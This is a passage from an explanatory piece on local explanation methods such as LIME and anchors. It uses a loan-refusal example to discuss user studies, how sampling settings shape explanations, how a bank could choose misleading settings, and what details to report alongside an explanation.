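| Income | 1 | 61% | 28% | 43% | 0% |
| Reoffending | 1 | 54% | 1% | 24% | 1% |
| First photograph | 1 | 41% | 30% | 30% | 2% |
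| Second photograph | 1 | 41% | 13% | 27% | 0% |
| Income | 2 | 71% | 8% | 54% | 8% |
| Reoffending | 2 | 46% | 17% | 43% | 2% |

Students with anchors made far fewer mistakes in four of the six rows, but they gave fewer right answers in every row. The rules mainly helped students know when not to guess. This is more valuable to a loan applicant who would act on a wrong guess than to someone who wants a rough picture of the whole model.

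The study is the most direct test of telling readers where an explanation applies, but it also changed the format from weights to rules. Rules are easier to apply, and on the income task students took 13 seconds per prediction with anchors and 28.5 seconds with LIME. No group saw LIME's weights together with a description of the region they applied to. A simulation in the same paper suggests that adding this description might not have been enough. Simulated users who applied LIME's surrogates to every new case were right 66% to 81% of the time. Restricting these users to cases within a certain distance worked less well than restricting them to cases where the surrogate gave a confident prediction.

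The sample was also small, which is common in this field. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 82.5% of 206 user studies did not justify their sample size.

### Precision depends on the samples

An anchor makes its region clear, but its precision still depends on D, the distribution used to sample perturbed inputs. The bank refuses applicants with incomes between 30,000 and 50,000 euros if they owe more than 8,000 euros. One in four of all its applicants owes less. If D follows the bank's applicants, and income and debt are independent, the rule "income between 30,000 and 50,000 euros" has a precision of 75% for the refusal. The algorithm then has to add a condition on debt to raise the precision.

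At another bank with the same scoring rule, only one applicant in 25 might have such low debts. A rule based on income alone would have a precision of 96% there, high enough to count as an anchor. The algorithm would leave out debt, because adding a condition reduces coverage. The applicant would conclude that the bank refuses almost everyone with her income, although repaying 2,000 euros of debt would get her the loan.

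For images, the choice of D is even less natural. The Alibi library lets users replace the patches outside a rule with their average value or with parts of another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues used parts of another picture and call the resulting samples "quite unrealistic".

Anchors are also least informative near a decision boundary, where many applicants most want an explanation. For one person whose predicted chance of a high income was only 57%, the anchor needed nine conditions, including race, sex, age and occupation. The inventors of anchors suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases, although readers could still generalise wrongly from its explanations.

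### When the explainer and the reader want different things

So far, this section has assumed that the explainer has no reason to mislead anyone. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this is often unrealistic. They distinguish cooperative contexts, such as debugging and scientific research, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute over a refused loan. A bank knows that an applicant may use its explanation to contest the decision, so it has an incentive to make the decision look incontestable. It can choose a convenient explanation from the many available for the same decision without outsiders noticing.

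The bank in the running example could avoid discussing its debt threshold without reporting a false number. If it draws samples around the applicant with a standard deviation of 500 euros, the debt coefficient is almost zero and income appears to be all that matters. At 2,000 euros, debt ranks first. The bank could send the applicant the 500-euro chart and truthfully describe it as the output of a standard method.

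Bordt and colleagues conclude that local explanations can't deliver the transparency that lawmakers want from them in such cases. Testing an explanation can at best show that it is consistent with the decision, so they think it is usually better to test the decisions themselves. Where society is unwilling to give the bank any discretion, they would forbid black boxes and require models that people can interpret directly.

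If a regulator fixed the distance and width in advance, the bank could no longer choose them case by case. But a width that reveals the debt threshold to one applicant can hide it from another who owes more. The argument shows that banks have the opportunity and motive to choose convenient settings, but not how often they do.

The argument is much weaker for developers who examine their own models, and Bordt and colleagues accept that local explanations have uses there. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation methods. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites research in which people debugged better when their understanding of a model matched its behaviour.

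Unlike the applicant, a developer can change the settings and query the model wherever she has doubts. If she sees a debt coefficient of zero, she can find the jump of 0.2 with one query at debts of 8,000 euros. Some of the lenders in the study by Chromik and colleagues worked this way, copying an odd case into an invented request and changing one value at a time. All six who thought aloud discovered that features interacted, though they often misjudged how much.

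The 11 participants whom Kaur and colleagues observed had access to the data and the model but still missed most of the problems. Molnar and colleagues point out that model-agnostic methods can produce a plausible description without any sign that something is wrong. Developers therefore need to check routinely, even when the chart makes sense.

### What to report with a local explanation

Some published work already includes part of what readers need. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) lists its LIME settings as 200 normally distributed samples, a ridge-regression surrogate and a kernel width of 0.1. Readers can use these details to spot possible problems. If the samples were spread as widely as standardised data, a width of 0.1 would leave the equivalent of about one useful sample, even with only three features.

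In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), the researchers ran LIME 20 times for each example to make the explanations more consistent, but this doesn't show how a different neighbourhood width would change them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns clinical researchers that LIME's results depend on the size of the neighbourhood and how the samples are made. But it also says LIME and SHAP address the same question, why a patient received a prediction, which could encourage readers to treat their answers as interchangeable.

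A reader would need six pieces of information to avoid the errors caused by an unstated neighbourhood. The middle column shows what the bank could tell the refused applicant, and the last shows whether any of the user studies above tested that item.

| Item | Example | Tested on users? |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How the score changes close to this application | No |
| Sampling rule | Income and debt varied independently, with samples spread evenly | No |
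| Distance | Measured in euros for each feature, with all samples weighted equally | No |
| Width | Income within 5,000 euros and debts within 1,000 euros | Partly: anchors give a region, but as a rule |
| Fit | No error on new samples from this range | No |
| Effect of other settings | With debts varied by up to 4,000 euros, the debt coefficient changes from 0 to −0.028 | No |

Some indirect evidence supports this list. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), a study of explanations for software testing, participants wanted an explanation to include the boundaries and the values on each side. But this shows only what they preferred, and for ordinary software rather than classifiers. The online study by Krishna and colleagues suggests that naming the method is a poor substitute for describing the question, since participants who knew the methods' names mostly chose between them by reputation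 or intuition. It also suggests that showing people two different results helps little unless they know why the results differ.

The full list might be too much for an applicant. Kaur and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which longer explanations overloaded readers. A developer or auditor could use all six items, but two sentences might serve the applicant better: "Changing your debts by less than 1,000 euros would not affect your score. Repaying 2,000 euros would raise it by 0.2, which is enough for the loan."
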